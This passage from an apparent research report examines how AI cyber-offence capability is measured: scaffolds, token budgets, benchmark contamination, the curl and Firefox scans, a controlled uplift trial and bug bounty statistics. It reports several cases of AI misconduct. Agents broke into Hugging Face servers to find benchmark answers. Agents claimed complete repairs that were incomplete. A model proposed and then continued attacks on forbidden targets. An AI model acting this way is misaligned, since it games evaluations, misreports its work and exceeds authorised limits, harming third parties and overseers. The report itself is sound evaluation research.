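With the laboratory's scaffold, the old model scores 30% and the new one 32%. With the practitioner's scaffold, they score 50% and 75%. If each tests only with their own scaffold, the laboratory will report a gain of 2 points between models and the practitioner a gain of 25, and both will be right about their own set-up. Of the 45 points between the lowest and highest scores, changing only the model adds 2 and changing only the scaffold adds 20. The other 23 appear only when both change, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the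 difference between the new model's scores of 32% and 75%.

OpenAI and XBOW together left at least one of the four cells empty. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3. XBOW used different tasks, compared GPT-5 with a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and gave no figures for o3. So the size of the combined effect is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's own tests missed a real improvement over o3. Pattern Labs, an outside tester whose results appear in the same system card, tested GPT-5 with 50 turns per challenge. It solved several challenges that o3 had failed, and its totals were 17 of 18 easy challenges, eight of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest capture-the-flag events, where it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

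Pattern Labs also concluded that GPT-5 does not enable people to find and exploit operationally relevant flaws. XBOW's results on live company systems count against that conclusion. They are weaker evidence against any claim about GPT-5 with plain tools, because XBOW's engineers had built their own expertise into the scaffold and the previous engine had also hacked live targets. It has since become harder to tell how much any one model contributes, because by April 2026 XBOW (2026) was using different models for different jobs within its system.

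### The same model with more tokens

AISI can make cleaner comparisons by keeping the model and scaffold fixed and changing only the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model.

AISI also estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the leading models on AISI's narrower hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The lower budget understated the pace of progress as well as the models' ability. Newer models gain more from larger budgets, so the upward trend among models released over the previous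 year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like a real intrusion.

Larger token budgets are not very expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks used by McFadyen and colleagues would cost $3,550 per model, which is little for a company deciding whether to release one. The returns do diminish, because each doubling of the budget added about the same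 number of percentage points to the success rate. Repeating the gain from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, a twentyfold increase, would take a budget of roughly a billion tokens.

Even so, the tests did not reach most models' limits. McFadyen and colleagues ran ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Of the five models they ran on The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens.

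How a tester divides the tokens also affects the results. In the non-hacking benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues studied, splitting a token budget among several short attempts helped least in environments where the model's changes persisted. Intrusions are similar, because an agent that starts over loses the passwords and footholds it has gained.

In AISI's hacking runs, the test software signalled to the model when it had succeeded, which may exaggerate the value of a large budget for some kinds of work. On an exam-style benchmark, repeated answers added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 without it. An intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but someone reading source code for unknown flaws often doesn't know whether they have found one, so AISI's results probably carry over better to exploitation than to vulnerability discovery.

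### Small models and the search for a flaw

If scaffolds matter this much, a weak model in a good scaffold might match a strong one. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, a buffer overflow that lets an outsider take complete control of a machine running its network file service. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small models the vulnerable function and told them where its input came from. All eight spotted the overflow, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Fort concluded that a company's advantage comes from its system, not the model.

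Others soon cited the result without its qualifications. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* listed Fort's experiment and a statement by the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as separate findings. A reader pointed out that the statement was a quotation from Fort's experiment.

The main objection is that Fort had already done the searching. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. After a critic noticed that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort gave the repaired code to six of the models three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong. Such errors matter much more in a search, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of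 the roughly 35,000 source files in FreeBSD's kernel would raise about 350 false alarms.

Fort answered the objection with a scanner that covers the whole kernel, described in *System Over Model*. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code. The scanner never runs the program. Three models went through both of Fort's experiments, so their results give a limited measure of the scaffold's effect.

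| Model | Single question: found flaw | Single question: cleared the fix | Scanner: found flaw | Scanner: cleared the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The smallest model stopped raising false alarms about the repaired code but missed the real flaw once. The scanner's task was also harder because it received the whole 1,653-line file instead of one function. Three trials per cell are too few to measure either change well.

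On the full kernel, the scanner ran for ten hours and produced hundreds of findings. Fort used coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The model fees for all of this work came to less than $100, not counting the time spent on review. This is good evidence that cheap models can find some unknown flaws without being told where to look, but weaker evidence about how many they miss. Fort tested the scanner on a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but chose that flaw because detection was most reliable there. Some of the other flaws were not found by any of the models.

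An independent replication shows that one run can be misleading. The blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models small enough for a home computer, and both missed the flaw. One of them, Google's Gemma, described a length check that the code does not contain. When clearbluejar repeated the steps that had failed, Gemma caught the flaw all 17 times and the other model caught it 11 times out of 14.

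Running the model repeatedly did not solve the problem of false alarms. Only one of the 30 findings from Gemma's first run described a real defect. The blogger, clearbluejar, then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to data that an attacker controls, and this cut the 30 findings to five. The FreeBSD flaw was not among the original 30. It passed the new stage all five times when clearbluejar submitted it separately, but no single run went from 50 files to a short list that included the flaw.

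These experiments weaken the idea that only a restricted model can find flaws of this kind, but they provide much less evidence that small models can develop the exploits. The FreeBSD overflow leaves room for about 304 bytes. Mythos Preview's attack code needed more than 1,000, so the model delivered it in 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none proposed doing this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, but Fort did not test them.

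### Known answers, hints and missing defences

Tests can also overstate ability by supplying a description of the flaw, as CyberGym does, or by switching off standard defences, as Wang and colleagues did in the main run of ExploitGym. Leaving out defenders has a similar effect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent took over both exercise networks when nobody defended them, and at least one of the networks had default and reused passwords.

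Published solutions are another source of error. OpenAI called GPT-5's scores probable lower bounds because of the limits of its scaffold, but the capture-the-flag puzzles were public, and a model that saw a solution in training may score above its real ability. These errors push the score in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which is larger. Agents may also search for solutions during a test. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for benchmark solutions broke into servers at Hugging Face. A score obtained that way does not measure ability at the set task, although the break-in is strong evidence of hacking ability.

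Heldt and colleagues tried to rule out known answers by using software flaws that were not public. They built five test environments, four around flaws they had investigated themselves and one around a protocol variant they constructed. They had reported some of the flaws privately, and the vendors had not yet patched them. Agents had up to three hours to write an exploit or a repair, and fixed programs rather than AI judges graded the results from 0 to 1. Average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across the environments. For comparison, the team ran three older systems on 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws, and the systems exploited 161 to 201 of them (77 to 96%).

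Heldt and colleagues say that their data cannot show that memorised answers explain the whole difference. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, and no system attempted both. The scoring also differs, because a 0.33 on the non-public tasks may reflect partial credit rather than a third of the flaws exploited. A better test would run the same models on one set of flaws before and after publication, with and without web access, to measure how much of a score comes from looking up the answer.

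In the study's seven matched pairs of attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a hint about where the flaw was in the source code improved one score, lowered two and left four unchanged. Locating the flaw may not have been the hard part in these environments, although seven pairs are too few to be confident.

Scores for repair can also be too high. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, so a benchmark that tries only the original exploit would have passed some software that was still vulnerable. In nine of the 12 non-public cases where an agent claimed a complete repair and the score was known, the repair was incomplete. Field reports that rely on what an agent says it achieved can be wrong in the same way.

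### Old models in new papers

Academic researchers often test models that others have already overtaken, whereas laboratories at least test their newest ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Where they had the data, they compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of ability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. The audit did not cover hacking, so these figures apply to it only by analogy.

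The true gap may be smaller. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. That figure may be more accurate, or researchers who record dates may take more care to choose recent models.

Readers often cannot tell how far such results generalise. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on, though this setting greatly affected GPT-5's score on CyberGym. The audit did not re-run any evaluations, so it cannot show how many conclusions would change with a better model.

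Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small handicaps can multiply. If nine features of a test each reduce performance to 90% of its potential, together they reduce it to 39%. Their estimates for individual features are less reliable, because in four cases the model changes along with the feature. The estimate for scaffolding, for instance, also involves a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it mixes the effects of the scaffold and the model.

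## Side-by-side comparisons by practitioners and in controlled trials

People who maintain software rarely test outdated models, because they can use whatever is newest. They also know their own code well enough to tell a real flaw from one that only looks real. But they usually lack a fair comparison, because few of them run two tools on the same code with the same budget before fixing anything.

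### Mythos Preview on curl

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts that weeks then passed without access. In the end someone who already had the model, whom Stenberg does not name, ran a scan for curl, and the report arrived on 6 May.

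The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw against the source. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fifth was a bug with no security consequences. The report also described about 20 other bugs, nearly all of them real.

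Three other AI tools (AISLE's system, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had already searched curl over the previous eight to ten months. Their reports led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview "was primarily marketing" and that the model had been no better at finding flaws in curl than the earlier tools, though he allowed that it might do better on other code. He still rates all the current AI tools far above conventional code analysers.

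A single low-severity find could come from a weak model searching code with many flaws or a strong model searching code with few. The expected number of finds is the number of remaining flaws multiplied by the chance of finding each one. A model with a 5% chance of finding each of 20 flaws will average one find, as will a model with a 50% chance of finding each of two. Stenberg acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the first tools had more bugs to find and easier ones. Epoch AI went further and took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

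Later finds showed that curl still had many flaws. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication by late May. In June, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, the most curl had ever published in one release. Arghire (2026), in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, describes them as the result of a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. If the 18 include the Mythos find, as Stenberg had planned, and the others were all in the code in early May, the scan found about 6% of them.

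Six of the 18 came from AISLE. Three of those six were memory errors, in which curl freed the same memory twice or kept using memory it had already freed. The Mythos report had stated that there were no memory-safety vulnerabilities. AISLE's AI system could evidently find these flaws, so either Mythos Preview is worse at this kind of search or the scan did not bring out the model's full ability.

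Many people found the other 17 flaws, using various tools over several weeks, and AISLE's own earlier scans had missed its six. Stenberg did not report what the scan cost or how long it ran. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that one pass with this set-up misses most of the flaws, but it could not tell how much of that is due to the model.

AISLE later claimed to have outperformed Mythos Preview in a direct comparison. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) reports that Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then scanned the code and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, all of low severity. Fort, whose company sells the system, considers the comparison unusually clean because Stenberg had published that result before AISLE started.

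Because of the timing, Fort could not have picked a convenient baseline afterwards, but the order of the scans still favoured AISLE. Suppose two tools are equally good and each finds a different six of 12 flaws. If the maintainers run one tool until it finds nothing more and fix its six flaws, the other tool will win a later comparison by six to nil, whichever tool they ran first.

No tool had come close to finding all of curl's flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more vulnerabilities for the October release, including one of high severity, a rating that curl had given only two CVEs since 2021. In November, OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted five. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic does not say which model the service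 uses.

The table shows what became of the reports from each scan. The figures for AISLE come partly from AISLE (2026) itself.

| Scan of curl | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | No defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Anthropic could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 9% for OSS-Scanner, because only four of the 45 reports described no defect at all, but a maintainer who cares only about security could put the rate at 89%. curl's standard also became stricter during the year. Tsai notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* that reports kept arriving even though curl stopped paying bounties in January. By autumn, the overloaded maintainers had begun to reject unlikely flaws that they would once have rated low, so some of the reports they rejected in November might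 have become CVEs in May.

### Firefox and the other early users

Mozilla got a far larger number from the same model. According to Mozilla figures quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 security bugs in Firefox 150, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

The two counts differ in scaffold as well as in model, so they don't show that Mythos Preview is 12 times better at finding flaws. Anthropic's own staff did the first search over two weeks in February, according to PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. Mozilla ran the later search through its own pipeline, after greatly improving its methods for directing models and filtering their output.

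A laboratory would also need to know which model Mozilla used. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. If Mozilla's "early version" was that checkpoint, Mozilla's count should be compared with the checkpoint's lower scores.

The 271 bugs are strong evidence that AI can find unknown flaws in a hardened browser, because Mozilla's engineers had to understand each bug to fix it. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. One of the bugs was 20 years old. The improvement in AI-generated bug reports also impressed the Firefox team, who write in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026)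 that such reports had been known mostly as "unwanted slop" only a few months earlier.

Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and has an interest in making the partnership look worthwhile and in reassuring Firefox's users. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes the number of flaws is finite and defenders can find them all. curl's experience gives some reason to doubt that they will do so soon. Several AI systems repeatedly searched its much smaller code base in 2026, and by November its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

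Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, and Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, also had early access through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reports that both saw Mythos Preview combine minor bugs into serious attacks. For example, a bug that leaks memory contents may look harmless on its own but can make a buffer overflow exploitable. This makes severity ratings less reliable, because maintainers usually rate each bug separately. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called Mythos Preview better than previous models and said it had helped strengthen some well-tested code, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

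Palo Alto Networks told Axios (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*) that it had found 75 bugs in its products with AI, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false positives, though the rate fell once the company gave the models more information about the software they were searching. If the 75 bugs are those left after checking, staff also had to dismiss about 32 false reports. The figures cover Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together, so they show what a well-funded team can do with the best available models but not which model is best. As a security company, Palo Alto Networks also profits if its customers believe that AI has made hacking much easier.

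XBOW's verdict was more mixed. It wrote on its blog that Mythos Preview was "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less good at validating exploits, and that the model could take instructions too literally and overstate the practical importance of what it found. XBOW sells the software around the model, so it benefits if people think a model alone is not enough. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, called a model "a brain without a body". But XBOW could have made that point without listing particular weaknesses.

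XBOW's criticism conflicts with Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms because it can build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. The set-up may explain some of the disagreement, since a model can check its work this way only if the scaffold lets it run the program. The curl scan checked suspected flaws by rereading the source. Cisco, another early user of such models, takes a harsher view than either. It warns in its published guidance that models' claims are wrong so often that "unreviewed output" is "worthless", and recommends making models support each claim with something a program or person can check.

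None of these appraisals shows how often the older models would have succeeded with the same money and staff. They do give laboratories useful information about human labour, since early users generally got the best results when experienced researchers directed the models and checked their findings. Lee Klarich, chief product officer at Palo Alto Networks, doubts that the need for expertise will slow attackers, who already have the skills that many defenders must learn.

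### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published a comparison that included the failed runs. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. Given about 3,300 lines of relevant code, o3 found the flaw in eight of 100 runs, and in 28 it described flaws that did not exist. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

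When Heelan increased the code to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw in only one of 100 runs. But while reading the other outputs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw, which became CVE-2025-37899. If Heelan had published only that discovery, readers would have learned that o3 could find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, but not that it usually missed a known one in the same code.

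The models are long obsolete, but the method is still useful to a laboratory because it measures the success rate of a single attempt on real software, which most field reports do not. o3 had eight successes and the other model had three, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so such a comparison needs more runs to show which model is better.

Heelan tested only one flaw, and made the task easier by choosing which code to show the models. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do if it had to search the whole kernel. A laboratory that wanted to check its benchmark in this way would need dozens of flaws, and someone other than the tester to choose the code for each.

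### Agents and professionals on a university network

In late 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested AI agents and people on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The participants were ten professional penetration testers, six existing agents, and ARTEMIS, a scaffold built by the Stanford team that ran the study. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid.

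Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. A laboratory would have concluded that professionals were still ahead if it had tested its model only with one of those agents, and the opposite if it had used ARTEMIS. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents raised more false alarms than people did and had trouble with programs that require a mouse and screen.

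Because the network was real, the Stanford team had no list of all its flaws, so they could rank the contestants but not calculate what share of the flaws each one missed. Ten professionals are a small sample, and a few stronger ones could have lowered ARTEMIS's rank considerably. For a laboratory, the study is most useful as a check on claims about autonomous ability. It cannot measure uplift, because it did not compare people with and without a model's help.

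### Forty testers with and without a model

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, measured that help directly. They recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience, matched them into 20 pairs with similar experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair a model. All 40 spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a company-style network, knowing only one address and which targets they had permission to attack. The network had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall. Participants could reach the internal networks only by first breaking into something in the outer zone.

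The testers who had a model used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yu and colleagues chose this setup partly because the model scored well on CyberGym and rarely refused authorised work. They also ran the setup once without a human tester, under the same time limit. Experts checked every claimed finding against logs and recordings, removed duplicates, and scored each finding from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a target.

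| | With the model | Without | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside them | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had both more findings and a higher score. If the model made no difference, a split that uneven would happen about four times in 10,000. Testers with the model averaged 9.4 findings in the top two grades of severity and those without it averaged 4.1, so the extra findings included serious ones.

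The testers with the model also got further into the network. They had at least one finding on 5.7 targets on average, compared with 2.55 for the others. Most of that difference arose because more of them got past the firewall. Those who did covered about eight targets each, with or without a model. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The gap between 65% and 15% is 50 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75.

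The highest score went to a tester who worked without the model. The unassisted testers also made 16 findings that no assisted tester made, 11 of them in the top two grades. Two unassisted testers broke into the internal networks through a gateway device. None of the assisted testers got in that way, and only one had the model try it. Of the 13 assisted testers who got in, 12 used the same web application, GoFinance. If a company hired five testers with the same model, the fifth might therefore add less than the company expected.

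### Where people made the difference

On its own, the model scored higher than the average tester in either group but did not reach the internal networks. Yu and colleagues infer that people and models together can make progress that is difficult for either alone. One run is very weak evidence that such progress is difficult for the model alone, because a model with the same 65% chance of getting in as the assisted testers would still fail 35% of the time.

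The logs are better evidence that people helped. On its own, the model kept working on a website program called SeaCMS, where it found many things but no way through the firewall. One tester saw the model get stuck on the same program and told it to go back to GoFinance, and it later got in. When the model told another tester it had run out of options, the tester asked it to look more widely, and it then found a way in. A third tester accepted the same judgement and stopped. These interventions took little time or technical skill, but a test that excludes people will count a run that needed one as a failure. The 20 testers intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight or nine minutes each.

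The result shows how little CyberGym scores cover, though it does not show that they are wrong. The hard part of the trial was often deciding which of several promising lines of attack to keep pursuing, and CyberGym does not test that choice. The trial used only one model, so its results are not enough to calibrate the benchmark.

The trial also suggests that some laboratory tests set their token budgets too low. The median assisted tester used about 470 million tokens, and one used more than 1.5 billion. AISI's limit for The Last Ones, its simulated company network, was 100 million. Testers who used more tokens tended to score higher, but the tokens may not have caused the higher scores, since a tester who is making progress has more reason to keep the model running. The cost was only about 5% of the $150 that each participant received.

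Checking the results took much more work when testers used the model. Testers with the model submitted 411 claimed findings, and those without it submitted 139. The experts rejected about a quarter of the claims from the assisted group and a fifth of those from the unassisted group. The model made the claims only slightly less reliable, but there were so many more of them that the experts had to reject about 105 instead of 27. Some errors were subtle, such as a real theft of passwords that one report listed under the wrong machine's address.

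### Staying within bounds

The 505 actions outside the permitted targets are a reason for caution about relying on human supervision to control a model. Four testers accounted for 87% of them, but even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers acted outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with two of 16 unassisted testers. In one case, the model suggested attacking a forbidden network, and the tester chose that suggestion from a list. The model later detected that the network was not a permitted target but continued because the tester had approved it.

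Practitioners report similar problems. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the past year. Sixty of the 159 mainly give the model a goal and let it work out the steps, and 43% of these said that the model straying outside safe or permitted limits was one of their most common problems. Among people who hand over less of the work, the figure ranged from 6% to 26%. Of all respondents, 85% would want a person involved even if a model could do the whole job alone.

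Only 13% of the survey respondents who used models said that their tools needed no human intervention, so a fully autonomous laboratory test represents a minority of current practice. The survey's percentages may not hold elsewhere, because Yu and colleagues recruited volunteers through security communities and almost all of the responses came from mainland China.

The trial comes closest of the studies here to measuring uplift, but it leaves out people with little expertise, who are the focus of many capability thresholds. Of the 40 participants, 26 had either extensive experience or a sustained record of independent testing, and only two were in the lowest category. Beginners might gain more because they have more to learn from the model, or less because they cannot tell when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues cite a study of reverse engineering in which the benefit varied with expertise and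 unreliable answers sometimes cancelled it out. To test a claim about beginners, a laboratory could use the same design with them and add a third group with the previous model to see how much of the uplift was new.

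## Bug bounty records

Trials like that one are rare because someone has to recruit the testers, build the network and check every claim. Bug bounty programmes do much of this work routinely, since outsiders attack real systems and each system's owner judges their reports. XBOW took its hacking system to the bounty platform HackerOne for that reason. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, writes that the company wanted to know whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and that the answer "had to be proven in the wild".

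A HackerOne record shows what happened to a report. The programme's staff mark a report as "triaged" when they accept it and "resolved" when they have fixed the flaw. HackerOne defines a "duplicate" as an issue that someone has already reported or that the staff already know about, and a "not applicable" report as one with no valid, reproducible problem. An "informative" report may be accurate but needs no action. The record also gives the flaw's severity and any payment. Before the curl project stopped paying, it offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

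Bug bounty records look like excellent evidence for checking a laboratory's conclusions. The person judging a report usually has no stake in how well a model scores, the targets have the defences their owners actually use, and the size of the bounty gives some idea of how much a flaw matters.

A bug bounty platform's record begins only when a hunter submits something, so a week of searching that finds nothing goes unrecorded. The record also omits what the hunter spent on computing, which model they used, and whether a person supplied the decisive idea. In the formula *R* = *N* × *p* × *v* × *a*, a platform has unusually good information about *v*, because it holds reports that never become public, but it lacks *N* and *a*.

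Most failed searches never lead to a report, so counting rejected reports misses them. Rejected reports include only the failures that the hunter mistook for successes. For example, a hunter who attacks 1,000 websites and reports only two flaws, both valid, has a valid-report rate of 100% but a success rate of 0.2%.

### curl's valid rate

curl has the best-documented record of a single programme through the arrival of AI. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) counts 81 real vulnerabilities found through the bounty since 2019, for which curl had paid over $90,000, or about $1,100 each. The table combines Stenberg's figures from several dates.

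| Period | Valid rate | Volume of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | About one in six | Less than half the 2025 rate |
| January to early July 2025 | About 5% | About two a week |
| Early 2026, before payments ended | One in 20 or 30 | Not stated |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% or higher | About double the 2025 rate |

By July 2025, about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one that claimed a new attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included a proof of concept and debugger output. The function it named did not exist, and the debugger output was fake. Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. With 5% of reports valid, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

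The 5% figure rests on very few cases. Two reports a week is about 50 in half a year, so only two or three would have been valid. The fall is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were one in six, three or fewer of 50 reports would be valid only about 2% of the time.

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. The move was a mistake, according to Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026), and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments. Report quality then recovered quickly. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, puts the valid rate at or above its 2024 level and adds that many more of the remaining reports described real bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, confirmed in October that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

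The valid rate in April 2026 was about the same as in 2024, but curl was receiving more than four times as many reports, so it was confirming more than four times as many vulnerabilities. Someone who followed only the valid rate would have seen no effect from two years of AI progress.

The end of payments may explain part of the recovery, because it removed a reason to send in guesses. On 4 February, only a few days after the change, Stenberg's early impression was that it might not make much difference. Better models probably explain more. In an informal social media poll by Stenberg, people from more than 25 other open-source projects said they saw the same trend. They included Firefox, whose maker has long paid for bug reports. Curl's change of policy can't have improved the reports that other projects received.

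A change in curl's reporting rules has since broken the series. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that, from 26 October 2026, reporters must send flaws of low or medium severity to GitHub. If one arrives on HackerOne, curl closes it as "informative". Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so an analyst who downloads curl's HackerOne record next year will see the valid rate collapse, whatever happens to the quality of the reports.

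### Who submits

The valid rate can fall even if no hunter or model gets worse. Suppose experienced hunters send a programme 100 reports, of which 16 are valid. The next year they do the same, but newcomers add 220 reports copied from a chatbot, none of them valid. The valid rate falls from 16% to 5%, while the number of real vulnerabilities stays at 16. The new reports show that a chatbot makes mistakes when a novice asks it for a vulnerability and doesn't check the answer. They are little evidence of what the same model could do for an expert with a good scaffold, which is what a laboratory needs to know.

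The bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd had different experiences in March 2026, although hunters on both could use the same public models. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports that HackerOne received a record 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier, and that the share of valid ones held steady at about 25%. Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Most of those submissions were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The models can't explain the difference, so it must come from who submitted reports and how each platform filtered them.

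Bugcrowd's investigation found that some security companies appeared to be submitting thin reports through networks of fake accounts and using the staff's verdicts to train their own AI systems. Even bad reports were useful to them, because a system in training also learns from rejections. A few such companies can lower the share of a platform's reports that are valid, while their accounts look like many independent hunters.

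Filters can raise the valid rate without any change in the models. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports in a month around the new year and then began to require a good track record on HackerOne, allowing newer researchers only limited submissions. HackerOne's steady 25% may be partly due to such rules and to the company's own AI screening, which it sells.

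AI can help researchers find more real flaws without changing the share of their reports that are valid. Intigriti, another platform, says that about 15% of a new researcher's reports have historically been valid, and gives the example of a newcomer who sends five reports in the time that two used to take. If 15% of those reports are still valid, the newcomer finds two and a half times as many real flaws in the same time. Intigriti also concedes that submission data alone cannot prove that AI caused the rise in volume.

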